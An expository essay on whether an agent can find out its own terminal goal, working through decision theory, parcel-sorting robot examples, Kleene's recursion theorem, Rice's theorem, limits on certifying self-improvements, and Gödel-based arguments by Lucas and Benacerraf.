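# Whether an Agent Can Discover Its Own Terminal Goal, and Whether Gödel's Theorems Stand in the Way

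## What it means to have a goal without knowing it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Textbooks usually assume that someone has already written down the agent's goal, but an agent can also act on a goal it cannot state. A person may work at something for twenty years before she understands what she was after, and a trained program may play, sort or steer well even though no line of its code states a goal. Whether such an agent could discover its ultimate goal is a question for logic, computability theory, statistics and the philosophy of mind. The question also invites comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern formal systems that can express statements about themselves.

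The basic terms come from decision theory. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action for each state or history. A *utility function* scores outcomes or whole histories, and the agent prefers higher scores. A *reward function* scores single steps, and the agent maximises the sum of those scores over time, with later steps counting for less. A *terminal goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means to its terminal goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with an agent whose scoring function counts paperclips. This agent would do scientific research if research led to more paperclips later, and it would not need to like science for its own sake to do the research well. Someone who watched only the years of research could easily mistake research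 for the agent's terminal goal, and so could the agent if it could not see its own scoring function.

Suppose a robot at the end of a conveyor in a parcel depot puts each parcel on a left or a right belt. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (which parcel is in front of the robot, how full the belts are, how much charge the battery holds) and a set of actions (left, right, drive to the charger). Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′; for example, the gripper might drop one parcel in fifty. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. A run of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is worth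 R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected value of this sum. The sum is a utility function over histories, though not every such utility function can be written as a sum over steps.

Instrumental goals follow from maximizing discounted reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each correctly placed parcel. If its battery has charge for five more parcels, sorting until the battery is empty is worth 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴, about 4.1. Driving to the charger first earns nothing for two steps, but if the robot can then sort a hundred parcels, the total is about 8.1. Charging first is the better policy, although R gives no reward for charging.

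This definition does not require the agent to hold a copy of R. The function may be stored in the robot's memory, or only in the notes of the engineer who trained it. Much of the theory also places the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller and never has to think about himself, so the question of what his own goal is does not come up. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, is made of the same pieces as the rest of it, and can reason about herself. The parcel robot is in Emmy's position. Its processor, its camera and whatever fixes its goal are all objects in the depot, and in principle it could study them as it studies parcels.

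### Where the goal sits

Imagine three versions of the robot that happen to sort alike.

One version of the robot has a program with a score table that gives 1 point for putting a fragile parcel on the left belt, 1 point for putting any other parcel on the right belt, and 0 for anything else. A short routine looks up the score of each action and picks the action with the higher score. This robot has an *explicit goal*, one stored as a separate, readable part of the program. An engineer could replace the table without changing anything else.

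For another version of the robot, engineers trained a neural network on a few million past placements. The network takes a camera image and outputs two numbers, and the larger one determines what the arm does. The network contains no table. If this robot has a goal, the goal is *implicit*, meaning that it isn't written down anywhere and shows only in what the robot does or in how the network is organised.

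The remaining version of the robot has the instruction "do what the depot manager wants". This is a *goal given by reference*, a goal whose content is whatever an outside source determines. The robot could understand the instruction perfectly and still not know which belt to use, because that depends on what the manager wants.

Each robot is ignorant of its goal in a different way. The one with the table may lack access to that part of its memory, and a software update would fix this. The trained network could have access to all its weights and still contain no sentence about parcels. The manager's robot has a sentence stating its goal but lacks the facts it needs to work out what that sentence requires. Real systems can also combine these cases. For instance, a trained network may have come to track the manager's wishes though nobody wrote that instruction.

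### What would count as finding out

"Discovering one's goal" can mean three different things. The easiest is having a correct description of the goal. The robot has one if its memory contains a file that correctly describes Unit 7 as putting fragile parcels on the left and everything else on the right, and the robot is Unit 7.

An agent that has a description of itself may still not recognise that it is the one described. Suppose the depot runs twenty robots, and Unit 7 does not know its own number. It could predict every move of Unit 7 without learning anything about what it will itself do next.

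In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) tried to build a program that starts with no notion of its goals and comes to ascribe one to itself. The program's sensors report which propositions hold in each state (block A is on block B, say) and which action the program has just performed. From its own runs, it learns a set of propositions such that its behaviour looks like an effort to reach a state in which all of them are true. It stores that set as its goal and uses it to explain its earlier moves, for example that one move achieved part of the goal and another set up a condition that a later move needed. Botelho and colleagues write that some architectures cannot see themselves as having goals at all, although an outsider may describe them that way. Others can interpret themselves as having goals, but this doesn't otherwise change their behaviour,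 and more sophisticated ones go on to adopt the goals and act on them. The experiment also makes recognition easier because the designers ensured that the actions the sensors report are the program's own, so it never has to work out whose goal it has found.

The robot may also lack certainty about its goal. After ten thousand parcels, it may have excellent grounds for thinking that it sends fragile ones left, but the next vase in an odd-shaped box may still go right. A proof from the text of its program would give a different kind of assurance. In a 1951 lecture, quoted at length in Fano and Graziani's *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (2011), Gödel similarly separated what we could know with mathematical certainty from what we could know only with "empirical certainty", based on enough instances or some other inductive inference. He was discussing whether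 a rule that produces mathematical statements produces only correct ones, but the distinction applies just as well to a robot's beliefs about itself. A robot that cannot prove what its goal is may still have good grounds for confidence about it.

An agent can also recognize itself in a description, and be quite sure the description is about it, even though the description is wrong.

### A robot that may have no goal

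Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) illustrates this predicament with a robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera, and averages the colour values of the image. Where the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at that spot, and moves on. Anyone watching would say that it exists to destroy blue objects. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which cannot read the robot's source code and learns about the robot only by watching it. Like the spectators, the module might well conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

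Two cases count against the claim that the robot has the goal of minimising blue. In the first, a grey projector casts a blue hologram, and the robot repeatedly zaps the hologram, without effect, while ignoring the projector. Teaching the side module how projectors work changes nothing, because the module does not control the laser. In the second, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours. The robot neither resists the lens nor corrects for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander considers saying instead that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms, but he rejects this description as fitted too closely to the data. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal of removing blue objects belonged to the people who commissioned the robot.

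One can object that the blue robot does have a goal, if a modest one. Engineers say that a thermostat works to hold a room at a set temperature, even though they know how it is wired. By the same standard, the robot has a goal because its firing keeps the number of blue objects down in the surroundings its designers had in mind, and its program explains how. A hologram is then a disturbance the robot can't correct, as an open window in January may be for the thermostat.

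A reader of Alexander's essay proposed a variant of the robot that makes a better case for there being a fact to find. This robot behaves exactly like the original, but it models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and has a utility function that gives blue cells negative value. Only the variant compares predicted outcomes by their score. If that difference matters to whether a machine has a goal, and it is hard to see why it would not, then having a goal is partly a matter of mechanism, and someone who opened the machine could find it. (There is a further problem of what the score refers to in a world that is not made of coloured cells.) Another reader doubted that the robot's "actual" wants matter to anyone, including the robot, and pointed out that a human can at least ask herself what she actually wants. He thought he would answer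 that he had some guesses and would like to defer to a smarter version of himself, which defines his goal by reference to that version's judgment.

The opposing view treats goals as summaries that an observer finds useful. It comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *intentional stance* means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise the idea as the claim that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well a model of it as an agent fits. Their own method examines the internals of a policy, but they say their definition still relies on the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also treats a description by goals as an optional perspective rather than an inherent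 property of the system. A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose states the agent cannot fully observe. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), the hidden states and the goal are part of the interpretation and need to exist only in the mathematical sense.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, develop this point with the example of a mouse in a maze. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which behaviour is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising that function" predicts it well. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, even aimless wandering perfectly fits the goal of reaching the black hole. They argue that whether the definition can exclude such a case depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They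 also ask how finely to describe the goal, since the mouse could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same problem arises with the depot robot. If every fragile parcel this year came from one glassworks, "fragile goes left" and "the glassworks' parcels go left" describe its behaviour equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their examples make a strong case against inferring a unique goal from behaviour alone, but a much weaker one against reading the goal from the score table, which an engineer can print out.

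The observer's view doesn't allow every description, either. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to Dennett and others an interpretationist account on which being interpretable as having beliefs and desires is enough for having them only if that interpretation explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The blue robot does badly by that standard, because the goal story gives wrong predictions for the hologram and the lens, while the short program gives right ones. So the side module is mistaken about its quest on either view, and even on the thermostat reading, the robot has much less than a quest. The two views also largely agree about the robot with the score table, because its goal is in the program and predicts what it does. The trained network is the hard case. If there is a fact about its goal, the robot might find it by looking inside itself. If talk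 of goals is a summary of behaviour, the robot is one more observer of its own conduct, perhaps with unusually good data, and discovering its goal means finding the description that best predicts what it will do, including in situations with unfamiliar rooms and lenses.

### Why the comparison with Gödel comes up

In every version of the problem, a system uses its own means of inquiry to examine itself. Gödel's proof is the best-known mathematical example of something similar. He represented formulas by numbers, so a formula of arithmetic, which is about numbers, could also be about itself. Science News' *Self as Symbol* describes how Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took up this loop in his thinking about the mind. The online essay *Strange Loops* traces self-reference from Gödel's theorems to embedded agents like Emmy.

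Gödel gave the comparison some encouragement in his 1951 lecture, where he said that if the human mind is equivalent to a finite machine in pure mathematics, it is a machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning". This might suggest that no agent could fully know its own goal. According to Zach's review, much of Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem* (2005) concerns the informal consequences that people can, and in particular cannot, draw from the theorems. Anyone who wants to draw such a consequence about goals has to say which truth about itself the agent supposedly cannot know, and whether the agent is trying to read that truth, prove it or infer it from evidence.

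## Reading the goal from one's own program

The parcel robot's most direct way to find its goal would be to read its own program. One objection is that it could never have the whole program in front of it. A complete description of the robot would have to cover the memory that holds the description, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Similarly, a floor plan hung in the depot that showed everything there would have to show itself, with a smaller plan inside it. If the objection were right, every agent would lack a description of some part of itself, and its goal might lie in that part.

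The objection fails because a program can use the same piece of text both as instructions to carry out and as material to copy. Here is a two-line program in the language Python that prints its own text exactly:

```
t = 'print("t = " + repr(t)); print(t)'
print("t = " + repr(t)); print(t)
```

The top line stores a copy of the bottom line as text under the name t. The bottom line has two print instructions. The first prints "t = " followed by the stored text in quotation marks (the function repr adds the marks), which reproduces the top line. The second prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces the bottom line. The output matches the program character for character.

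The program stores only its bottom line and rebuilds the top line from it by adding "t = " and the quotation marks. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019), a set of lecture slides, gives the general recipe, in which a program contains a description of part of itself and code that prints both that description and the rest of the program. The draughtsman can also avoid the regress in the floor plan by writing "a copy of this sheet hangs here" at the right spot on the wall. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) proves that for any alphabet of at least three symbols, there is a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that prints its own description when started on a blank tape.

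### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program that can print its own text can also keep the text in memory and work on it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. To state it, number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φ_e for the function that program e computes. This function may be partial, meaning that for some inputs the program runs forever and returns nothing. A function is total if it has a value for every input. Kleene's recursion theorem is then:

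For every total computable function f there is a number e such that φ_e = φ_f(e).

The function f can be thought of as a mechanical rule for rewriting programs, such as deleting every tenth line. Whatever the rule, at least one program does the same thing after the rewriting as before, though its text may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out that the rule f(x) = x + 1 changes every program's number, yet by the theorem some program computes the same function as the next one on the list.

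The proof uses a function b. For each number x, let b(x) be the number of a program that first runs program x on input x and, if this returns a number m, then behaves like program m. Writing down that program is routine even if running it would never end, so b is total. Then f(b(x)) is a total computable function of x, and some program k computes it. Let e = b(k). Program e runs program k on input k, obtains f(b(k)), which is f(e), and then behaves like program f(e). So φ_e = φ_f(e). Robert Soare called this proof "very short but mysterious". Some of Kleene's students once asked him how he had found it, and according to Moschovakis he answered, perhaps facetiously, that he had just fiddled around with one of the assumptions.

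The theorem implies, as Keller (2010) puts it informally in *The Recursion Theorem*, that a program can have access to its own code. Suppose an engineer writes a program g with two inputs, n and y, and wants n to be the text of the running program. Let f(x) be the program that runs g with its first input fixed at x. By the theorem, there is an e with φ_e(y) = g(e, y), so program e does exactly what g would do if its first input were the text of e.

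For the robot with the score table, g could contain the usual sorting routine and one extra command that finds the score table in the text n and displays it. The theorem then guarantees a program that sorts as before and can also report its own table. An agent with an explicit goal can therefore find that goal by inspecting its own program. In practice nobody would use Kleene's construction for this, because it is easier to let the robot read its program file. The theorem shows that a program can have its own full text without contradiction, but not that every program already has it. A robot with neither the file nor a built-in copy cannot look up its table until somebody changes the software.

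The program text is also only a small part of the robot. The contents of the robot's memory change while it reads, and a word-for-word copy of everything in memory would leave no room for anything else. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about their agent Emmy, who cannot store an accurate and detailed model of her environment because she is part of it and smaller than it. But the program text stays the same during a shift, and the table is a tiny part of it. The robot also doesn't have to know its unit number to find its goal this way. If all twenty robots in the depot run the same program, a robot cannot tell from the text which of them is Unit 7, but they all have the same table.

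A score table in the program is the robot's goal only if the robot uses it. Suppose the program contains two score tables, and the robot switches from the first to the second when some long calculation ends. To know which table the robot will use in the long run, a reader has to know whether the calculation ever ends.

### What no general procedure can decide

This is a case of the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing showed that the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single program gives the right answer for every program and input.

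Suppose a program h could always tell whether program number x stops on input y, with h(x, y) equal to 1 if it stops and 0 if it runs forever. An engineer could then build a program g that takes a number x, computes h(x, x), stops if the answer is 0, and loops forever if the answer is 1. Like every program, g has a number, say j, and can be run on j. If g stops on j, then h(j, j) was 0, which means that g runs forever on j. If g runs forever on j, then h(j, j) was 1, which means that g stops on j. Both cases are contradictory, so h cannot exist. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but no program can recognise all the cases in which the run never ends.

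The trained network's goal is at best implicit, so there is no table in which to look it up. One can still pick a utility function U and ask whether the network's behaviour maximises it. Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to such questions. It states that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property is one of behaviour if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples are whether a program always returns an output and whether it adds numbers correctly.

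The proof turns any supposed test for such a property into a test for halting. This outline follows the appendix of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Let P be the property and q a program that has it. Assume that a program which never returns anything lacks P. (If such a program has P, apply the argument to the property of lacking P.) Take any program x and input w, and build a program M that works as follows. On an input y, M first runs x on w and discards the result. If that run ends, M computes and returns q(y).

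If x stops on w, then M computes the same function as q and has P. If x runs forever on w, then M never returns anything and lacks P. A procedure that could decide which programs have P could therefore be used to decide whether x stops on w. No procedure can do that for all x and w, so no procedure can decide P.

Now let P be "this program's behaviour maximises U", where the program takes a history of observations as input and returns an action. This property concerns only behaviour, and it is non-trivial provided that some program maximises U and a program that never returns an action does not. For example, a robot might do arithmetic before it touches its first parcel. It searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and if it finds one, it starts sorting and never makes a mistake. (The delay does not matter, because only the choice of action counts in this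 model.) Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so determining whether this robot maximises U would settle the conjecture. The engineer could replace this search with any other calculation, so a procedure that judged all such robots correctly would solve the halting problem. Hence no general procedure decides, for every program, whether its behaviour maximises a given U.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw the corresponding conclusion for AI safety, that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a non-trivial standard. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list Rice's theorem with Gödel's among the limits on reaching perfect certainty by deduction. They observe that most proofs in this group combine Cantor's diagonal method with the liar paradox. This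 shared method is a large part of why the results look alike, but the argument above involves no axioms or formal theory, only programs that stop or do not. Brcic and Yampolskiy also describe Rice's theorem as covering any "sufficiently complex" property, which is misleading because even a very simple property of behaviour, such as "returns 0 on input 0", is undecidable.

### How far Rice's theorem reaches

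An agent that wants to know its goal needs to examine only its own program. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not determine how hard any particular program is to analyse. The robot with the score table, for example, looks up two scores and chooses the higher, and where it puts one parcel has no effect on the next. A proof that its behaviour maximises the total score therefore takes a few lines. A checker that is never wrong must give up or run forever on some programs, but this matters to the robot only if its own program is one of them, and engineers can design programs to be easy to check.

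Rice's theorem also doesn't cover questions about how a program works inside, such as whether the choice routine reads its scores from a table at a particular address. The answer can differ between the table robot and the trained network even when they sort identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every computable function has infinitely many programs, since one can always pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it. Rice's theorem covers only properties that don't depend on which of these programs computes the function. If having a goal is partly a matter of mechanism, as the grid-modelling variant of the blue robot suggested, then the differences between these programs matter, and the theorem doesn't rule out examining them.

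This helps the trained network only a little. Nothing in logic prevents it from printing all its weights, but somebody would still have to say which pattern of weights counts as a goal. Questions about internals can also be undecidable. For example, whether the robot with two tables ever switches depends on whether a calculation ends.

Finally, the halting problem and Rice's theorem depend on programs having no limit on their running time. Suppose the robot's sensor reports one bit for each parcel, fragile or not, and a shift ends after ten parcels. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete sequences of observations. The robot decides after each bit, so it can face 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 situations across all possible shifts. If the program always returns an action, a checker can run it in each situation and compare its placement with the score table. The program maximises the total score exactly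 when all 2,046 placements are right, assuming every sequence has some chance of occurring. If the score depended on combinations of placements, the checker would also have to consider placements the program does not make. With two belts, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete histories of observations and placements, few enough for a laptop to work back from the last parcel and find the best choice at each point.

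This kind of check can reveal things the robot would hardly ever learn by watching itself. Suppose one parcel in five is fragile, independently of the others, and the program's only fault is that it sends the tenth parcel to the wrong belt when all ten are fragile. This happens in about one shift in ten million. The exhaustive check covers all 1,024 possible sequences, so it finds the fault.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) states conditions under which an agent's expected score in an uncertain environment can be computed exactly. The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and a fixed number of steps. Each decision has a time limit, and the agent takes a default action if its program exceeds it. The probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can compute. The possible histories then form a finite tree, and a program can add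 up the value of every branch. Each condition is needed. For example, if the rewards could be arbitrary computable real numbers, a program could approximate two agents' scores as closely as anyone liked but could not always tell whether one was higher, because no program can decide in general whether two such numbers are equal.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that are guaranteed to reach a terminal state in finitely many steps, instead of trying to establish alignment afterwards for an arbitrary model. Guaranteeing only that each decision ends is not enough. A robot could, after sorting t parcels, run a program x on input w for t steps, then sort the next parcel correctly if x has not yet stopped and put it on the wrong belt if x has. Each decision takes finite time, but over an unlimited working life the robot maximises the score only if x never stops on w, so a general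 method for checking such robots would have to solve the halting problem. A guarantee that the robot's whole run ends is much stronger. If the sensor can report only finitely many things at each step, and the robot eventually shuts down whatever the sensor reports, then the tree of possible runs is finite and a checker can go through all of it.

A finite check can still take too long to complete. A hundred one-bit observations give 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking a billion sequences a second would take some 40 trillion years. Brcic and Yampolskiy class such obstacles separately, as intractability. This is the limit that matters for actual machines. A robot with fixed memory has finitely many internal states, so whether a calculation stops is decidable in principle. If the robot gets no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. But a memory of N bits has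 2^N states. The trained network always returns its two numbers after the same number of steps, and its camera can produce only finitely many images. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out checking the network's behaviour over a fixed number of parcels, but there are too many possible images to check in practice.

### Checking a proposed replacement

An agent that has read its own program may consider changing it. Moser and colleagues ask whether an automated procedure can reliably decide which updates to accept. They model the present agent as a program p and the proposed update as a program q. A score J measures how good a program's behaviour really is, and need not be computable. A *certifier* V(p, q) must always stop and return 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". It is *sound* if it accepts only genuine improvements, those with J(q) > J(p), and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

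Their main theorem is that no certifier V is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Choose a program p that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that can use its own code. On input 0, q runs V(p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. If V accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no improvement on p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, which is an improvement, so V is incomplete. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take at least two values, such as expected reward in a random environment.

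Moser and colleagues grant that for certifiers this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that is good if V rejects it and bad if V accepts it, and a further theorem about searching. A *searcher* only has to return one improvement whenever a given generator of proposals offers any, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the generator's code. Even so, no searcher can do this for all generators. To prove it, they construct a generator with only one proposal that could be an improvement. That proposal runs the searcher and outputs 0 exactly when the searcher selects it.

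Letting the certifier toss coins doesn't help either. If it always stops and errs with probability at most 1/3, an ordinary program can try every coin sequence, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete certifier without coins, which cannot exist. Hiding the certifier's code makes it harder for an adversary to build the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

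These are worst-case results that depend on strong assumptions. Programs may run without limit, candidates may run the certifier as part of themselves, and the certifier must be fully automatic and right about every pair of programs. The theorems therefore don't cover a procedure that consults a human. It is also easy to guarantee soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by accepting everything. A more useful certifier accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine". This certifier is sound but misses some real improvements.

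Moser and colleagues show that a searcher can try every candidate if computing time and the number of proposals are limited. It runs each candidate for at most T steps and returns the first whose score within those steps beats the present agent's. The argument using the contrary candidate no longer works, because that candidate would have to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher takes longer than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

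But the guarantee now covers only what happens within T steps. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the present agent solves each one just after the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An updated agent solves one task within the limit, eight after it and one not at all, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. This happens even though nobody is trying to fool the searcher and no program refers to itself. Moser and colleagues prove that such a chain of updates exists for any even number of tasks. They suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

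None of this prevents an agent from reading its goal or from making sure that an update preserves it. The parcel robot can compare its score table with the one in the new program, entry by entry. But it cannot have a general method that accepts as an update every possible program whose behaviour scores better by that table, and no others.

### Predicting one's own actions

An agent that knows its goal may still be unable to predict what it will do, because perfect self-prediction has a logical limit. Suppose there is a prediction routine that takes any program and any situation, always stops, and is supposed to return the action the program will take. An engineer could build a robot that, when a parcel arrives, retrieves its own code, runs the routine on that code and the present situation, and does the opposite of the result. If the routine returns "left", the robot uses the right belt,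 and vice versa, so the routine is wrong about this robot on every parcel. The engineer could do this with any such routine, so none predicts all programs correctly. Keller uses the same construction to prove an undecidability result, in which a machine obtains its own code, runs the supposed decision procedure on itself, and does the reverse.

An observer who knows how the contrary robot works can always predict its choice by running the routine and betting on the other belt. The prediction fails only when the robot receives it before choosing and acts against it. If an engineer rebuilt the robot to consult the observer's method, that method would fail too, but some other observer could predict the rebuilt robot.

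Even a robot that isn't built to contradict its own predictions can get stuck if it tries to predict itself by simulation. If its full procedure for choosing a belt begins by simulating that same procedure in the same situation, each simulated robot must first simulate another, and no parcel ever moves. The regress from the floor plan does occur here, because a program can contain its own full text but cannot run all of itself as one step in its own run and still finish. The robot can avoid this by using a shortcut to predict its choice. The robot with the table, for example, can look up where a fragile parcel will go as soon as the sensor has registered it.

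Knowing its action in advance can even prevent an agent from evaluating the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that compares actions by the outcome it expects given each one. If the agent is already certain that it will not take action A, then A has probability zero, and the formula for the expected outcome given A comes to 0/0. The agent therefore cannot work out what A would have been worth.

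Brcic and Yampolskiy collect more general limits on self-knowledge. They report that David Wolpert found limits on a device's ability to observe, predict or control the universe it is part of. They also report a later extension of his work, according to which nobody can model the universe completely from within it. That extension concerns a complete model, and an agent's goal may be a very small part of one. They add their own result on the limited self-awareness of agents, but they only sketch a proof and mark it as not rigorous.

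A goal is a rule for scoring outcomes, and an agent's actions follow from that rule, its observations and a good deal of computation. An agent can therefore know its goal before it has worked out what to do. A chess program can have an accurate statement of its goal, to checkmate the opponent, and still need ten minutes to find its next move. Even the contrary robot can find out what governs its behaviour without predicting anything, by reading the single line of its program that instructs it to do the opposite of the prediction.

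## Knowing one's own code and knowing that one is right

A robot that has read its own program can then prove things about itself, for example that it sorts every parcel by its score table. Gödel's theorems limit what can be proved, so they could prevent an agent from discovering its goal at this step. Several philosophers have used them to argue that a machine cannot know which machine it is. If that were true without qualification, a robot could hold its own program in memory and still be unable to know that the program was its own.

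### Gödel's two theorems

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference, set out so exactly that a program can always tell whether a list of formulas is a correct proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel published his two theorems in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives them roughly as follows, with a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser:

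First incompleteness theorem: every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete.

Second incompleteness theorem: no such system can prove its own consistency.

Both theorems concern proof within one particular system. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, can prove it. The theorems do not apply to some weak systems. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and a program can decide whether any statement in it is true.

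To prove the theorems for a system F, Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof. "Number x codes a proof of formula number y" is then a relation between numbers, and F can check it by calculation. Write ⌜D⌝ for the number of a sentence D, and Prov(y) for "some number codes a proof in F of formula number y". The *diagonal lemma* then provides a kind of self-reference:

For every formula A(x) with one free variable x, there is a sentence D such that F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

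For example, if A(x) is "x is even", then F can prove that D is true exactly when D's own number is even. To construct D, let s(n, m) be the number of the sentence obtained by replacing x with m in formula number n. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of s(x, x)", let k be its number, and let D be the sentence B(k). Since D is obtained by replacing x with k in formula number k, its number is s(k, k). D is the statement that A holds of s(k, k), and F can calculate that s(k, k) is ⌜D⌝, so F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The self-printing program in the previous section used the same device. Here B appears once as a formula and once, through its number k, as a quotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into the self-reference, because the lemma guarantees that D and A(⌜D⌝) are true or false together, but not that they mean the same thing.

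Applying the lemma to the formula "x is not provable in F" gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

If F proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove Prov(⌜G⌝), from which ¬G follows. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G. But G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G, and no number does, so G is true. F does not prove ¬G either, provided that it never proves a false claim that some number with a checkable property exists. (Rosser removed this proviso by using a more complicated sentence.)

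The second theorem follows because F can carry out this argument itself, and so proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

### From Lucas to Benacerraf

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Any program that outputs mathematical statements corresponds to a formal system whose theorems are those statements. If the program is consistent and can do arithmetic, it never outputs the system's Gödel sentence. But a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that the sentence is true, so she can do something the program cannot. Since this holds for any program, she is not a program. The physicist Roger Penrose made similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994.

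Few logicians accept the argument. The standard objection, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The program can prove this conditional statement too, so the person has an advantage only if she can also see that the system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how much this would require. Suppose we add the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. The conjecture is equivalent to a claim about all whole numbers that a computer could check case by case. If it is false, Peano Arithmetic can verify a counterexample, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system is consistent. A person who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore settle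 the Riemann Hypothesis and every other conjecture of the same form.

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in 1951. Someone who knows with mathematical certainty that the axioms of F are correct also knows that F is consistent. F cannot prove its own consistency, so she knows something that F cannot prove. Hence, if some program produces exactly the mathematics that humans can know, humans cannot be certain that everything it produces is correct. Gödel described such a machine as unable to understand its own functioning completely. He believed that no such program exists, but he did not claim that his theorems proved it. In conversations with the logician Hao Wang, he said that if there were one, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it worked correctly.

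The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar result without knowing of Gödel's lecture, which appeared in print only in 1995. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), he looked for the assumptions that would make Lucas's argument work. Suppose that a person can prove only truths, and that a certain machine W meets three conditions:

- She can prove that W is able to do basic arithmetic.
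- She can prove that everything W proves is something she can prove.
- W can prove everything she can.

The person can argue that her results are consistent, because they are all true. Given that she can match W, she can then prove that W is consistent, and given that W can match her, W can prove this too. By Gödel's second theorem, a machine that does arithmetic and proves its own consistency is inconsistent. She can prove everything W proves, so she must have proved something false, which contradicts the starting assumption.

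Lucas concludes that no machine can match the person. Benacerraf points out that she could also avoid the contradiction if she could not prove one of the other two conditions. In his words, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." She needs W's program to state W's consistency in the form Gödel's theorem requires, and she might never discover that program from the machine's output alone.

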